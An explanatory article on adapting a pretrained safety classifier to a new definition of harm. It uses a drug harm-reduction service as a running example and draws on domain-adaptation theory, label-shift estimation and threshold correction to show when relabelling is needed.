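# Retargeting a safety classifier to a different definition of harm

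## What does a safety classifier learn from its labels?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a program that reads what people write to an AI system, or what the system writes back, and scores whether the text breaks a content policy. Companies use guards with their chatbots to block harmful requests and replies, and to select logged conversations for human review. Developers build most current guards by further training a language model on many thousands of example messages, each with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". People or other AI models assign these labels by applying a written policy that sets out what is forbidden, what is allowed and which exceptions hold.

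The organisation that deploys a guard often did not help write that policy. A hospital, a drugs charity and the maker of a children's game can all download the same model, but each would define harm differently. Retargeting means making an existing guard enforce the deployer's own definition of harm without rebuilding it from scratch. The work required depends on what the guard learned from its original labels.

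### From a message to a verdict

Reflection, an AI company, released one such guard in 2026. It takes a user's request, optionally with the assistant's reply, and outputs 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in the company's policy (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026). The guard flags an item when any score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the deployer changes it. Other guards give their verdict in words. Qwen3Guard generates "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and names a category (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It has eight categories of harm, plus a ninth for jailbreaks, which are requests crafted to get round a model's safeguards.

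Reflection's team trained Iris on 60,361 labelled records, along with a larger set to which a bigger model had assigned probabilities. A jury of language models produced the labels by judging each item against the policy. For a message with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and score *s*, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

Suppose the labellers would mark a certain kind of message as harmful a fraction *p* of the time. If the classifier gives these messages a score *s*, its average loss on them is −*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*), and setting the derivative to zero gives *s* = *p*. The ideal score is therefore the probability that the labellers would call the message harmful. Harm enters the calculation only through the label *y*. Reflection's jury was already an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. It matched the majority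 of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

Developers report a guard's quality with a few standard measures. Suppose 10 out of 100 messages are harmful, and a guard flags 12 messages, 8 of which are harmful.

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. It is low whenever either of them is low.
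- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard flags: 4 of 90, or 4.4%.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the threshold and measures ranking. It is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. Ten harmful and 90 harmless messages make 900 pairs, and a guard that orders 855 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5.

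Teams with few reviewers often fix the false-positive rate first and then measure recall. When Ovalle and colleagues let their guard flag at most 5% of safe items, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests. Here, as in every measure above, the test set's labels determine what counts as harmful. If those labels follow the same policy as the training labels, a high score shows only that the guard has learned that policy well.

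### A perfect guard with the wrong rule

A drug harm-reduction service gives people who use drugs practical advice on avoiding injury and death, whether or not they intend to stop. Such a service might install a safety classifier trained on labels that mark questions about how to take illegal drugs as unsafe. The rule behind those labels is the old definition of harm, and the service's written policy is the new definition. The service wants people to ask about dosage, but it also wants to stop people who promote false cures for addiction, which the old definition left out. The two definitions divide 10,000 messages as follows.

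| Messages | Number | Old definition | New definition | The guard's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about safe dosage | 600 | unsafe | safe | flags them wrongly |
| Offer drugs for sale | 200 | unsafe | unsafe | flags them rightly |
| Promote false cures | 100 | safe | unsafe | misses them |
| Everything else | 9,100 | safe | safe | lets them through rightly |

If the guard is perfect under the old definition, it flags exactly 800 messages. Under the new definition, its precision is 200/800 (25%), its recall is 200/300 (67%), and its F1 is 0.36. In three quarters of the messages it blocks, users are asking the question that the service exists to answer. More training on the old labels would not change this, because the guard already matches all of them.

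The failure is also easy to overlook. The guard agrees with the new policy on 9,300 of the 10,000 messages, an accuracy of 93%, because the old and new definitions label only 700 messages differently (the disputed items). Prevalence, the share of traffic that breaks the policy, falls from 8% to 3% under the new policy. Someone who checked the guard on 50 random messages would find, on average, three or four disputed items.

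The numbers are invented, but real services have had this problem. Gomes and Sultan (2024), in *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, describe platforms treating harm-reduction advice as promotion of drug use. In 2018 Facebook deleted Sesh Safety, a group of 50,000 people who mainly shared such advice, even though its moderators removed any buying or selling. The Loop, a British organisation legally accredited to test drugs, also had posts removed. The evidence consists of individual cases and a reading of platform rules, so it shows that such removals happen but not how often. Platforms also seldom disclose whether a classifier or a person made the decision.

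Platforms' rules on drugs differ a good deal. Meta's standards bar users from admitting to personal drug use unless they also mention help to combat it, TikTok bans showing or using drugs but allows campaigning for drug-law reform, and Telegram's terms do not mention drugs. Even organisations with a caring purpose disagree about the 600 dosage questions. *A Typology of Moderator Practices and Community Guidelines*, a review of online mental health communities, found that some allow harm-reduction discussion while most prohibit instructional or promotional content about substances. One community asks members to avoid specifics about quantities, and another forbids naming drugs or prescribed dosages.

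The same split appears among chatbots. *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* reports a test in which ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 explained how to use a wheel filter, a device that removes particles from a solution before injection. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 declined.

### How definitions come to differ

Two policies can cover the same harm but set the severity cutoff at different points. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had annotators label the same set of images under five written policies. The share labeled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. Those two policies are deliberately odd, so the range is wider than a deployer would usually see. Qwen3Guard's developers tried to account for some of this variation by including a strict mode and a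 loose mode for contested items.

Exceptions can matter as much as the main rule. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) includes two of the policies given to guards in its experiments. One, for Meta's Llama Guard 4, says that AI models should not provide professional medical advice. The other, which follows the industry consortium MLCommons, counts medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation. A reply about dosage that warns of the risks and recommends seeing a doctor could break the first policy and satisfy the second. Both policies list drug trafficking or distribution as a violation, much as both definitions in the running example forbid sales.

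Some deployers need categories that a general-purpose guard lacks. The games platform Roblox has rules on paid random items and against directing users off the platform, which few other organisations would think to label. Nvidia's researchers expected such gaps when they built the public training set described in *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). They started with 12 core categories and let annotators describe any other risk in their own words, which yielded nine more categories.

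Analyses of the same dataset can disagree about which harms it covers. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, clustered the prompts of five public benchmarks and found that WildGuardMix, a widely used set, emphasises self-harm. Shaona Ghosh, a co-author of that paper, and colleagues ran a topic analysis on the same dataset and found suicide and self-harm poorly represented. A deployer would do better to read a sample of the items than to trust a category list.

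Policies on hate speech also have to say which groups they protect. The MLCommons-based policy forbids dehumanising people over protected traits but allows content about non-protected groups and criticism of ideologies. A deployer with a longer list of protected traits would disagree with its labels on every insult aimed at the added groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found them both too strict and too lax on hate speech aimed at groups. What counts as harmful also depends on the audience. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dating content, which may be acceptable in a product for adults but inappropriate in one for users under 18.

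Datasets also differ in whether they label the request, the reply or the whole exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared prompt labels with exchange labels on 42,000 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models and found only weak agreement. Under 4% of the responses were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. Models often refuse harmful requests, and whether such an exchange counts as unsafe is a policy choice. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found policies less consistent on prompts than on responses. It hypothesizes that some benchmarks allow borderline prompts on the expectation that the model will answer safely, while others would block them.

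### How far published definitions diverge

The public datasets do not seem to share one rule for what counts as harmful, since the guard that scores higher on one dataset can score lower on another. In the Qwen team's comparison, the guard WildGuard reaches an F1 of 0.89 on prompts from Aegis, the predecessor of Aegis2.0, while Google's ShieldGemma (9B) reaches only 0.70. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, WildGuard drops to 0.72 and ShieldGemma rises to 0.82. The datasets contain different kinds of text, which could account for part of the swing. But WildGuard's errors on the OpenAI set lean towards false positives, as one would expect if it applies a stricter rule than the one used for the labels.

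The gap widens when the test follows one company's own policy. Nandwana and colleagues at Roblox built a test set of 2,872 exchanges on which policy experts labelled the responses. Llama Guard 3 scores an F1 of 0.849 on the public benchmark HarmBench but 0.035 on the Roblox set, and WildGuard scores 0.862 and 0.151. Unfamiliar categories cannot explain all of this drop, because well over half of the 892 violations in the Roblox set fall under headings that most guards share, such as terrorism, hate speech, sexual content and illegal goods. An F1 of 0.035 means that Llama Guard 3 caught at most about fifty of the 892, so it must have missed hundreds in categories it nominally covers. Roblox evidently sets a much lower threshold for violations in those categories. The company's own guard scores 0.796 when its training includes examples generated from Roblox's policy, and 0.203 without them.

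*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a similar result with social media posts. It compared Llama Guard with Llama 4, a general-purpose model from the same family, under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often allowed targeted insults and profanity that the policy explicitly defines as rude, and it judged several instances of nudity safe. Llama 4 followed the policy on the insults.

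Disagreement also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 and several language models acting as judges on the same queries. Every judge called fewer than 10% of the violence queries safe. In a second category, where the harm was less explicit, Llama Guard and most of the judges called the majority of queries safe, but one judge, Gemma 3 27B, differed from the rest. An average over categories can therefore hide the category where a deployer's rule differs.

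A more direct approach is to check labelled items against another policy. Suleymanov and colleagues did this with CourtGuard, a system in which language models debate an item using the text of a policy. Where the system disagreed with a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the case, and the label was changed only if all three agreed with the system. The team changed 14.67% of labels in their sample of BeaverTails and 14.44% in their sample of ToxicChat, two public datasets. The reviewers didn't look at items where the system and the label agreed, so they would have missed any that both got wrong. They also had access to the system's reasoning, which may have swayed them. Reflection's researchers, using two language models as judges, found that the labels on about 16% of public benchmark items conflicted with their own policy.

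Changing the labels raised Llama Guard 4's accuracy on BeaverTails from 50% to 63% and WildGuard's from 80% to 89%, although neither guard had changed. Differences this large often exceed those developers cite when they present a new guard as an improvement.

### Definition, error and wording

A label can clash with a deployer's policy because the labeller followed a different rule or made a mistake, or because the policy's wording doesn't settle the case. Suleymanov and colleagues found cases of the first two and at one point describe them all as label noise. In ToxicChat, some conversations were labelled toxic because of the prompt, although the reply was empty. An empty reply is harmless under a policy that judges replies, so the clash comes from different definitions of harm. In BeaverTails, a plain description of the foxglove plant that mentions its toxicity was labelled "unsafe", and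 in HarmBench, a reply that set out precursors and steps for making fentanyl was labelled "safe". These look like mistakes, since it is hard to think of a policy under which either label would be right.

Labellers disagree even when they share a rule. Annotators for Aegis2.0 agreed about 74% of the time, and those for BeaverTails about 82%. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a fresh annotation of WildGuardMix prompts in which 72.5% kept their label, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of ordinary prompts. Changes in both directions, concentrated where intent is hard to read, look more like uncertain labelling than a new rule. This pattern is not conclusive, because labels on the harm-reduction service's disputed items also change in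 both directions. A better test is whether a short description, such as "asks about dosage", predicts which labels change.

The two problems should also look different in the guard's scores. If labellers split 60 to 40 on a message, training pulls the score towards 0.6, which shows the uncertainty. If every labeller called dosage questions unsafe, the score will be close to 1 even though that label is wrong for the service. Taking the majority of several labels per item reduces slips but doesn't correct a rule that all the labellers shared. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) draws the same distinction for hate-speech datasets, where guidelines and categories differ between datasets and annotators also disagree within each one.

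Ambiguous wording in a policy is a separate problem. If a policy allows "safe dosage information", two careful labellers could disagree about whether that covers a person who has already been drinking. Models that judge by a written policy are also sensitive to its phrasing. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested language models as safety judges with rewritten policies, and between 2.9% and 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Different judges flipped on different items, which suggests a weakness in each model more than a set of inherently ambiguous cases. A deployer who mistakes a wording problem for a difference of definition may gather new labels when a clearer sentence would have been enough.

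Where the definitions actually differ, the deployer has four options. The easiest is to move the threshold, which changes how many messages the guard flags but not how it ranks them. The deployer can also train a new output layer on the guard's unchanged internal activations, using items labelled under the new definition. A third option is to put the new policy in the prompt and rely on the guard to apply it. The last is to relabel the training data under the new definition and retrain the guard.

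## What kind of shift is a change in the definition of harm?

Which of these options can work depends on what has changed between the guard's training data and its new job. Researchers in domain adaptation, who study classifiers that learn from one body of data and then work on another, sort such changes with a little probability. Let *x* be a message and *y* its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a randomly chosen item is message *x* with label *y*. It factors in two ways:

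p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each message is, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given message gets a given label, which depends on the labelling rule. The other product is p(y), the prevalence of each label, times p(x|y), which describes what harmful and harmless messages look like. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines three basic shifts, each of which changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same product unchanged.

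| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | How the harm-reduction service might meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of messages | The label of any given message | Users write in slang that the training data lacked |
| Label shift | The prevalence | What harmful and harmless messages look like | Sellers and promoters of false cures both post twice as often |
| Concept shift | The label of a given message | The mix of messages | The service replaces the old definition with its own |

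The names for these shifts vary. Kouw and Loog call label shift "prior shift", and Sousa, Alexandre and colleagues call concept shift "response shift" in *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (2017).

In the running example, the change of definition is a concept shift. The service receives the same 10,000 messages under either definition, so p(x) is fixed, but the probability that a dosage question counts as harmful drops from 1 to 0, and the probability for a false cure rises from 0 to 1. Kouw and Loog give a medical example of concept shift, in which a model learns to predict "complications" and the hospital later counts additional outcomes as complications.

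Although prevalence fell from 8% to 3%, the change is not label shift, which would require harmful messages to look the same as before. Dosage questions made up three quarters of the harmful messages under the old definition and make up none of them under the new one. Prevalence is a poor guide to how much the rule has changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If the traffic had contained 600 false cures instead of 100, prevalence would have stayed at exactly 8% even though 1,200 labels changed.

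### Real deployments mix the shifts

When a service installs a public guard, the traffic usually changes along with the rule. Its users might ask about drug-checking results or injection filters, which few public datasets cover, and the share of sales posts might jump after a rival site closes. Sousa and colleagues use the term "complete shift" for cases where p(x) and p(y|x) both change. Kouw and Loog regard such combinations as the hardest setting, where learning is often impossible unless a method can exploit some relation between the old and new data. The categories can also overlap. If sales posts and false cures both double while every message keeps its label, the change is both label shift and covariate shift.

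When the texts and the rule both change, poor test results are hard to interpret. Llama Guard 3's performance collapsed on Roblox's test set, where both were different. Llama Guard 4 scored higher on BeaverTails after reviewers corrected the labels, and because the texts stayed the same, only the labels can explain the gain. A deployer can likewise have reviewers relabel some of the guard's old training items under the new policy. Any label that changes then reflects the new rule or a labelling mistake, not a change in traffic.

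The distinction matters because a developer can often correct for new traffic without new labels. Under covariate shift, the developer can weight each old training item by p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that messages common in the new traffic count for more. The developer can estimate both quantities from unlabelled text. Under concept shift, the corresponding weight would be p_new(y|x)/p_old(y|x). Lemberger and Panico (2020) point out in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* that the developer generally has no new labels from which to estimate it. In the running example, even the correct weights would not help much, because they would be zero for every dosage question labelled "unsafe", and the old data contain no dosage questions labelled "safe" to replace them.

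Much research on concept shift deals with rules that drift over time, as when a machine's behaviour changes with age. The usual remedy is to retrain at intervals on recent labelled data. Lemberger and Panico describe a guarantee for this case, but it requires consecutive rules to disagree on a smaller share of items than the learner's target error rate. When the harm-reduction service switches policy, the correct label changes overnight for 7% of its traffic, and nobody has yet labelled anything under the new rule.

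### Why traffic alone cannot reveal the new rule

No algorithm, however good, can work out a deployer's definition of harm from its users' messages alone.

1. Services A and B receive exactly the same messages, but B's rule gives every message the opposite label from A's.
2. A developer offers to adapt a guard for each of them, using the guard's old labelled data and a large sample of the service's unlabelled traffic. These data are identical for A and B.
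3. The same algorithm with the same data produces the same classifier for both services.
4. On any message, that classifier agrees with one service and disagrees with the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.
5. At least one service therefore gets an error rate of 50% or more, which is no better than tossing a coin.

More traffic or a larger model doesn't help, because the argument holds for any amount of traffic and any model size. An algorithm that makes random choices has the same problem on average. The problem also arises when the rules conflict on only some questions. Suppose A allows dosage questions, B forbids them, and they agree on everything else. Across the 600 dosage questions, the classifier's mistakes for A and for B add up to 600, so one of the services gets at least 300 wrong verdicts.

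Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a stronger result, in which no training item changes its label. They placed the old data on the odd-numbered points of a line and the new data on the even-numbered points, so that simple classifiers could hardly tell the two sets apart. Two candidate rules agree on the odd points and give opposite labels on the even ones. For any learning algorithm, one of these rules leads to an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. A learner can therefore fail even when the new inputs resemble the old ones and the rule is unchanged on everything seen so far.

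The same paper shows that reweighting can increase error. In one example, all of the new data comes from a region that is rare in the old data, and the labeling rule there has flipped. A classifier trained on the old data without reweighting happens to label the new data correctly. Reweighting towards the new data raises the error from 0 to nearly 100%, because the classifier then closely fits the old labels in the region where they are wrong. The harm-reduction service could have the same problem. Its traffic probably contains far more dosage questions than the guard's training set does, so matching the training set to the traffic would give extra weight to hundreds of dosage questions labeled unsafe.

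### A bound on the error under the new definition

Domain adaptation theory also offers a positive result, which gives an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for every classifier *h* in a given family,

new error(*h*) ≤ old error(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

The old error is how often *h* is wrong on the old data under the old definition, and the new error is how often it is wrong on the new traffic under the new definition. The divergence *d* measures how much the two bodies of text differ. To compute it, take any two classifiers in the family and find how often they disagree on the old text and how often on the new. Twice the largest gap between those rates, over all pairs, is *d*. A developer can estimate it without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell old messages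 from new ones. If the classifier can do no better than guess, *d* is close to zero. (With finite samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

The last term, *λ*, is the joint error. It is the smallest possible sum of old error and new error for any single classifier in the family:

*λ* = min over *h′* of [old error(*h′*) + new error(*h′*)]

To prove the bound, let *h\** be the classifier that achieves this minimum. On the new traffic, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, their rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher on the new traffic than on the old data. On the old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of *h* on the new traffic is therefore at most its error on the old data plus ½*d* plus *λ*, where *λ* is the sum of *h\**'s errors on the old data and the new traffic.

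If the guard's training messages resemble the service's traffic, so that *d* = 0, and the guard is perfect under the old definition, only *λ* remains in the bound. Any classifier must be wrong about each disputed item under one definition or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 7%. The old rule achieves that minimum, so *λ* is 7%. The bound therefore limits the guard's error under the new definition to 7%, which is exactly its actual error. This error rate seems tolerable only because the bound, like accuracy, counts all messages equally.

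When *λ* is large, no single classifier suits both definitions, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the old data alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new data. However, one of their main examples is a spam filter that moves to a new user, where people "generally agree on what is spam and what is not", and they expected labelling rules to differ little in practice. A change of policy deliberately breaks that assumption. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes from the last term that adaptation can fail even when the two bodies of text are identical.

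Estimating *λ* requires labels under the new definition, and even with them, *λ* is usually too hard to compute for large families of classifiers. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved a similar bound that replaces *λ* with the share of items on which the two rules disagree, measured on the old data or the new, whichever is smaller. A deployer can estimate this share directly. For example, if reviewers relabel 200 random training items and 14 change label, the share is about 7%, give or take 3.5 percentage points.

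### What a written policy adds

Zhao and colleagues also built an example in which one classifier can satisfy two definitions. The old data are numbers between −1 and 0, and the old rule labels the upper half 1. The new data are numbers between 1 and 2, and the new rule labels the *lower* half 1. A classifier that outputs 1 for everything between −½ and 1½ is correct on both datasets. The researchers then shift both sets onto the range from 0 to 1, which makes them look identical. The old rule now assigns 1 to the upper half of that range and the new rule assigns 1 to the lower half. Every classifier is wrong about each point under exactly one of the two rules, so the joint error rises from 0 to 1.

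They meant this as a warning against methods that make old and new data look alike, but it also explains why a written policy can help. A message alone is like the overlapping numbers, because "how much is a safe dose?" doesn't show which policy applies. If the guard's input includes the policy as well as the message, the two cases have different inputs. A single function can then return "unsafe" for a dosage question under the old policy and "safe" for the same question under the new one, so the joint error can in principle fall to zero. Policy-conditioned guards, which are trained to read a policy supplied with each item, rely on this.

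The impossibility argument no longer applies either. Services A and B have the same traffic but different policies, so they no longer hand over identical data. How much this helps depends on the guard. If its verdicts don't change when the policy text changes, A and B still get the same classifier, which still misclassifies at least half of the disputed items for one of them.

Even a guard that does use the text can fail in two ways, as a simple inequality shows:

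P(verdict ≠ intended label) ≤ P(verdict ≠ correct reading) + P(correct reading ≠ intended label)

The guard may misapply the policy, or the policy may not express what the deployer wants. Better training can reduce the first kind of error but not the second, which comes from how the policy is written.

*Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) analyses a closely related problem. In zero-shot learning, a classifier must recognise classes for which it has no labelled examples. Here it gets a description instead, a table of how often each class shows each attribute, such as a visible tail in lions or sheep. The detectors that find attributes may not work on the new classes, and nobody can bound that error without labels. The description may also fit more than one class. The paper measures this second problem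 by assuming perfect detectors and finding the hardest situation consistent with the table.

Their smallest example has two equally common classes and two attributes, each of which appears in half the items of each class. In one possible case, items in one class have both attributes or neither, while items in the other have exactly one, so counting attributes separates the classes perfectly. Items in both classes could instead have both attributes or neither, in which case the attributes carry no information about the class and every classifier is wrong half the time. The table is the same in both cases because it describes attributes one at a time and leaves out how they combine.

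Policies often have gaps of this kind. For example, a policy with separate rules on dosage and on alcohol may not settle the case of someone who has already been drinking. Even a model that interpreted both rules perfectly would have to guess. Written policies are usually more informative than a table of frequencies because they can state combinations and exceptions explicitly, so the worst case is probably rarer for a guard than in the mathematics. The deployer has to fill any gap that remains with another sentence or a labelled example.

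### Relabelling types instead of items

The service's new definition looks complicated when written as 10,000 labels, but it can be written with just four, one each for dosage questions, sales, false cures and everything else. The old and new definitions use the same content types and differ only in which types they count as harmful. With *k* types there are 2^*k* possible definitions, or 16 here, and one correct label per type is enough to identify the right one.

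This makes a large difference to the number of labels needed. In standard learning theory, the guaranteed gap between a learned classifier and the best one in its family shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes a much faster rate, which Castelli and Cover proved in 1995. They assumed that the data come from a mixture of two components and that unlabelled data are enough to identify them. The learner then only has to decide which component gets which label, and its error approaches the lowest possible level exponentially fast as the number of labels grows.

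Suppose reviewers apply the new policy correctly to 90% of items and make their mistakes independently. A single label for a type would then be wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote over five labels 0.9% of the time, and a majority vote over nine 0.09% of the time. With five labels for each of the four types, 20 in all, the service would have about a 97% chance of getting its whole definition right. However, the labels have to cover every type. False cures make up 1% of the traffic, so a random sample of 100 messages would contain none of them 37% of the time.

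A written policy already supplies many of the labels, because a sentence such as "questions about dosage are allowed" labels a whole type of question at once. The deployer can then use reviewers' labels to check that the sentence means what they intended.

This depends on knowing the types. Castelli and Cover assumed that the true components were known, as *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) points out, but a real clustering method finds only approximate ones. An advertisement written in the style of friendly dosage advice could be grouped with the dosage questions and given their "safe" label, and more labels for that type wouldn't correct the mistake. Clusters may also follow the wrong feature, such as the name of the drug or the language of the message, and mix buyers, sellers and people asking for help. *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification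 under the cluster assumption* studies the more general assumption that items in the same cluster tend to share a label. It concludes that, even under this assumption, one can expect unlabelled data to reduce only the part of the error that arises inside clusters.

A new definition can also make some messages within a type harmful and leave the rest safe. If 60 of the 600 dosage questions involve alcohol and the policy forbids answering those, labelling the whole type "safe" mislabels those 60. The deployer can split the type in two, but a policy with many exceptions may need so many splits that labelling types takes nearly as much work as labelling items. Some distinctions also depend on information that isn't in the message. For example, labels on message types can't express a rule that treats adults and teenagers differently unless the guard also receives the user's age.

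Severity is a different problem because it varies by degree and has no natural types. Two policies on insults might rank every message in the same order, from mild teasing to threats, and disagree only about where to start blocking. Moving the threshold may be enough to switch from one policy to the other, so relabelling types would be clumsy.

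## When is it enough to move the threshold?

Moving the threshold is enough if a deployment differs from the training data only in how common harmful messages are. Suppose half of a guard's training messages were harmful, and the guard is then used on a service where only 8% are. It will flag too many messages, because those that looked borderline in training are now usually harmless.

### Correcting for a new prevalence

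Label shift changes only the prevalence *π*. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, write out the probability of harm before and after such a shift using Bayes' rule. The relation between the two is simplest in odds, the probability that a message is harmful divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × [*π*_new / (1 − *π*_new)] ÷ [*π*_old / (1 − *π*_old)]

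With two classes, correcting for a change in prevalence amounts to moving the threshold. When prevalence falls from 50% to 8%, the formula multiplies every message's odds by 0.087. A message with a score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 0.35, or a probability of 26%. Because the multiplier is the same for every message, the ranking doesn't change, and flagging messages with a new probability of at least 50% is the same as flagging those with an old score of at least 0.92.

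The deployer can estimate the new prevalence without new labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a method for this, called black-box shift estimation because it needs only the guard's verdicts.

1. Measure the guard's recall and false-positive rate on held-out messages with old labels. Suppose they are 80% and 5%.
2. Run the guard on the new, unlabelled traffic and count how much it flags, say 17%.
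3. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged, so the flagged share must equal recall × *π*_new + false-positive rate × (1 − *π*_new).
4. Solve for the prevalence: *π*_new = (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 16%.

With more than two classes, a confusion matrix *C* replaces the two rates and records how often the guard gives each verdict for each true class. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the new prevalences as *C*⁻¹ times the observed shares of each verdict. The guard may be inaccurate, but in the two-class case its recall must differ from its false-positive rate, or the prevalence calculation divides by zero. A small difference also magnifies sampling error. If the two rates are only 10 points apart, a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the prevalence.

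Another method, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares with the confusion matrix method, starts from the old prevalence and corrects every score with the odds formula. The average corrected score becomes the next estimate of the prevalence, and the two steps repeat until the estimate settles. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) notes that this method beat the confusion matrix method in earlier comparisons when the scores were accurate probabilities. Guards' scores often don't meet that condition. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard gave less reliable confidence estimates, although they were among the strongest classifiers it tested.

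Label shift is an unusually easy problem. Maity and colleagues proved that old labelled examples are as valuable as new ones for learning what each class looks like, since the classes are assumed to look the same as before.

### Why the correction misses a new definition

In the running example, the service receives the same 10,000 messages before and after it changes its policy. The guard flags 8% of them, with 100% recall and a false-positive rate of zero under the old labels. The estimator therefore gives a prevalence of 8%, the same as before, so the multiplier is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. But the true prevalence under the new definition is 3%.

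Lipton and colleagues proved that, under label shift, the distribution of the guard's verdicts stays the same exactly when the prevalence does. A change of definition on unchanged traffic also leaves the verdicts the same, because the guard's only input is the message, so the method can't distinguish a new definition from no change. Lipton and colleagues also suggest checking the label-shift assumption by reweighting the old messages by the estimated change in prevalence and testing whether they resemble the new ones. When only the definition changes, the messages would match, and the check would pass even though the assumption is false.

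Supplying the true prevalence would not help much either. A fall in prevalence from 8% to 3% multiplies all odds by 0.36. A dosage question with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.76 and still gets flagged, while a false cure with a score of 0.1 drops to 0.04, even further below the threshold.

### When the ranking survives

Some changes of definition leave the ranking of messages intact. Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, studies a condition called posterior drift, in which the old probability of harm is a strictly increasing function of the new one. If message A was more likely than message B to count as harmful under the old definition, it still is under the new one. A concept shift of this kind is a monotone drift. Scott also allows the mix of messages to change at the same time. This broader condition covers label shift, because label shift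 multiplies all odds by a constant, which preserves their order.

Moving the threshold can be enough when two policies differ in how severe content must be to count as harmful. Suppose labellers with a permissive policy mark mild teasing as harmful 2% of the time, insults 30% and threats 95%. Under a stricter policy, the figures are 20%, 80% and 99%. A guard trained on the permissive labels would miss most insults at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.1 would flag insults and threats without flagging mild teasing, so the deployer only has to find the new threshold.

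For some goals, choosing the new threshold requires no new labels. If a service has enough staff to review 3% of its messages and wants to find as many violations as possible, Scott's result implies that it should review the 3% with the highest old scores. This holds whatever the increasing function is, and the service can find the cutoff from unlabelled traffic. The proof assumes that the old scores are good estimates and that the old data covered every kind of message in the new traffic. A service that wants a particular false-positive rate or the best F1 needs labels, because both depend on which messages violate the new rule.

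The function also has to be *strictly* increasing. If the old labellers had marked every insult and every threat as harmful, an ideal guard would score both at 1. Its scores would then contain no information about which is more severe, so no cutoff could separate them.

### What a higher threshold does for the harm-reduction service

The service's guard might likewise give dosage questions and drug sales the same score. Suppose instead the sales score above 0.92 and the dosage questions between 0.7 and 0.9, perhaps because the original labellers agreed less about the questions. A threshold of 0.92 then flags only the 200 sales posts. Precision rises from 25% to 100%, recall stays at 67%, and F1 rises from 0.36 to 0.80. If the dosage questions scored higher than the sales, raising the threshold would stop flagging the sales first, and F1 would never exceed 0.36.

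No threshold separates the 100 false cures from the 9,100 ordinary messages. Both counted as safe under the old definition, so the classifier scores them about the same. To catch all the false cures, the service would have to flag every message, which would give an F1 of 0.06.

The deployer can often tell that the old ranking no longer works by comparing the two policies. The ranking may still work if the new policy only forbids more or only allows more, but not if it does both. Dosage questions went from unsafe to safe and false cures went from safe to unsafe, so the old policy ranks dosage questions as more harmful than false cures, and the new policy requires the opposite order. Neither moving the threshold nor applying an increasing function to the scores can reverse that order.

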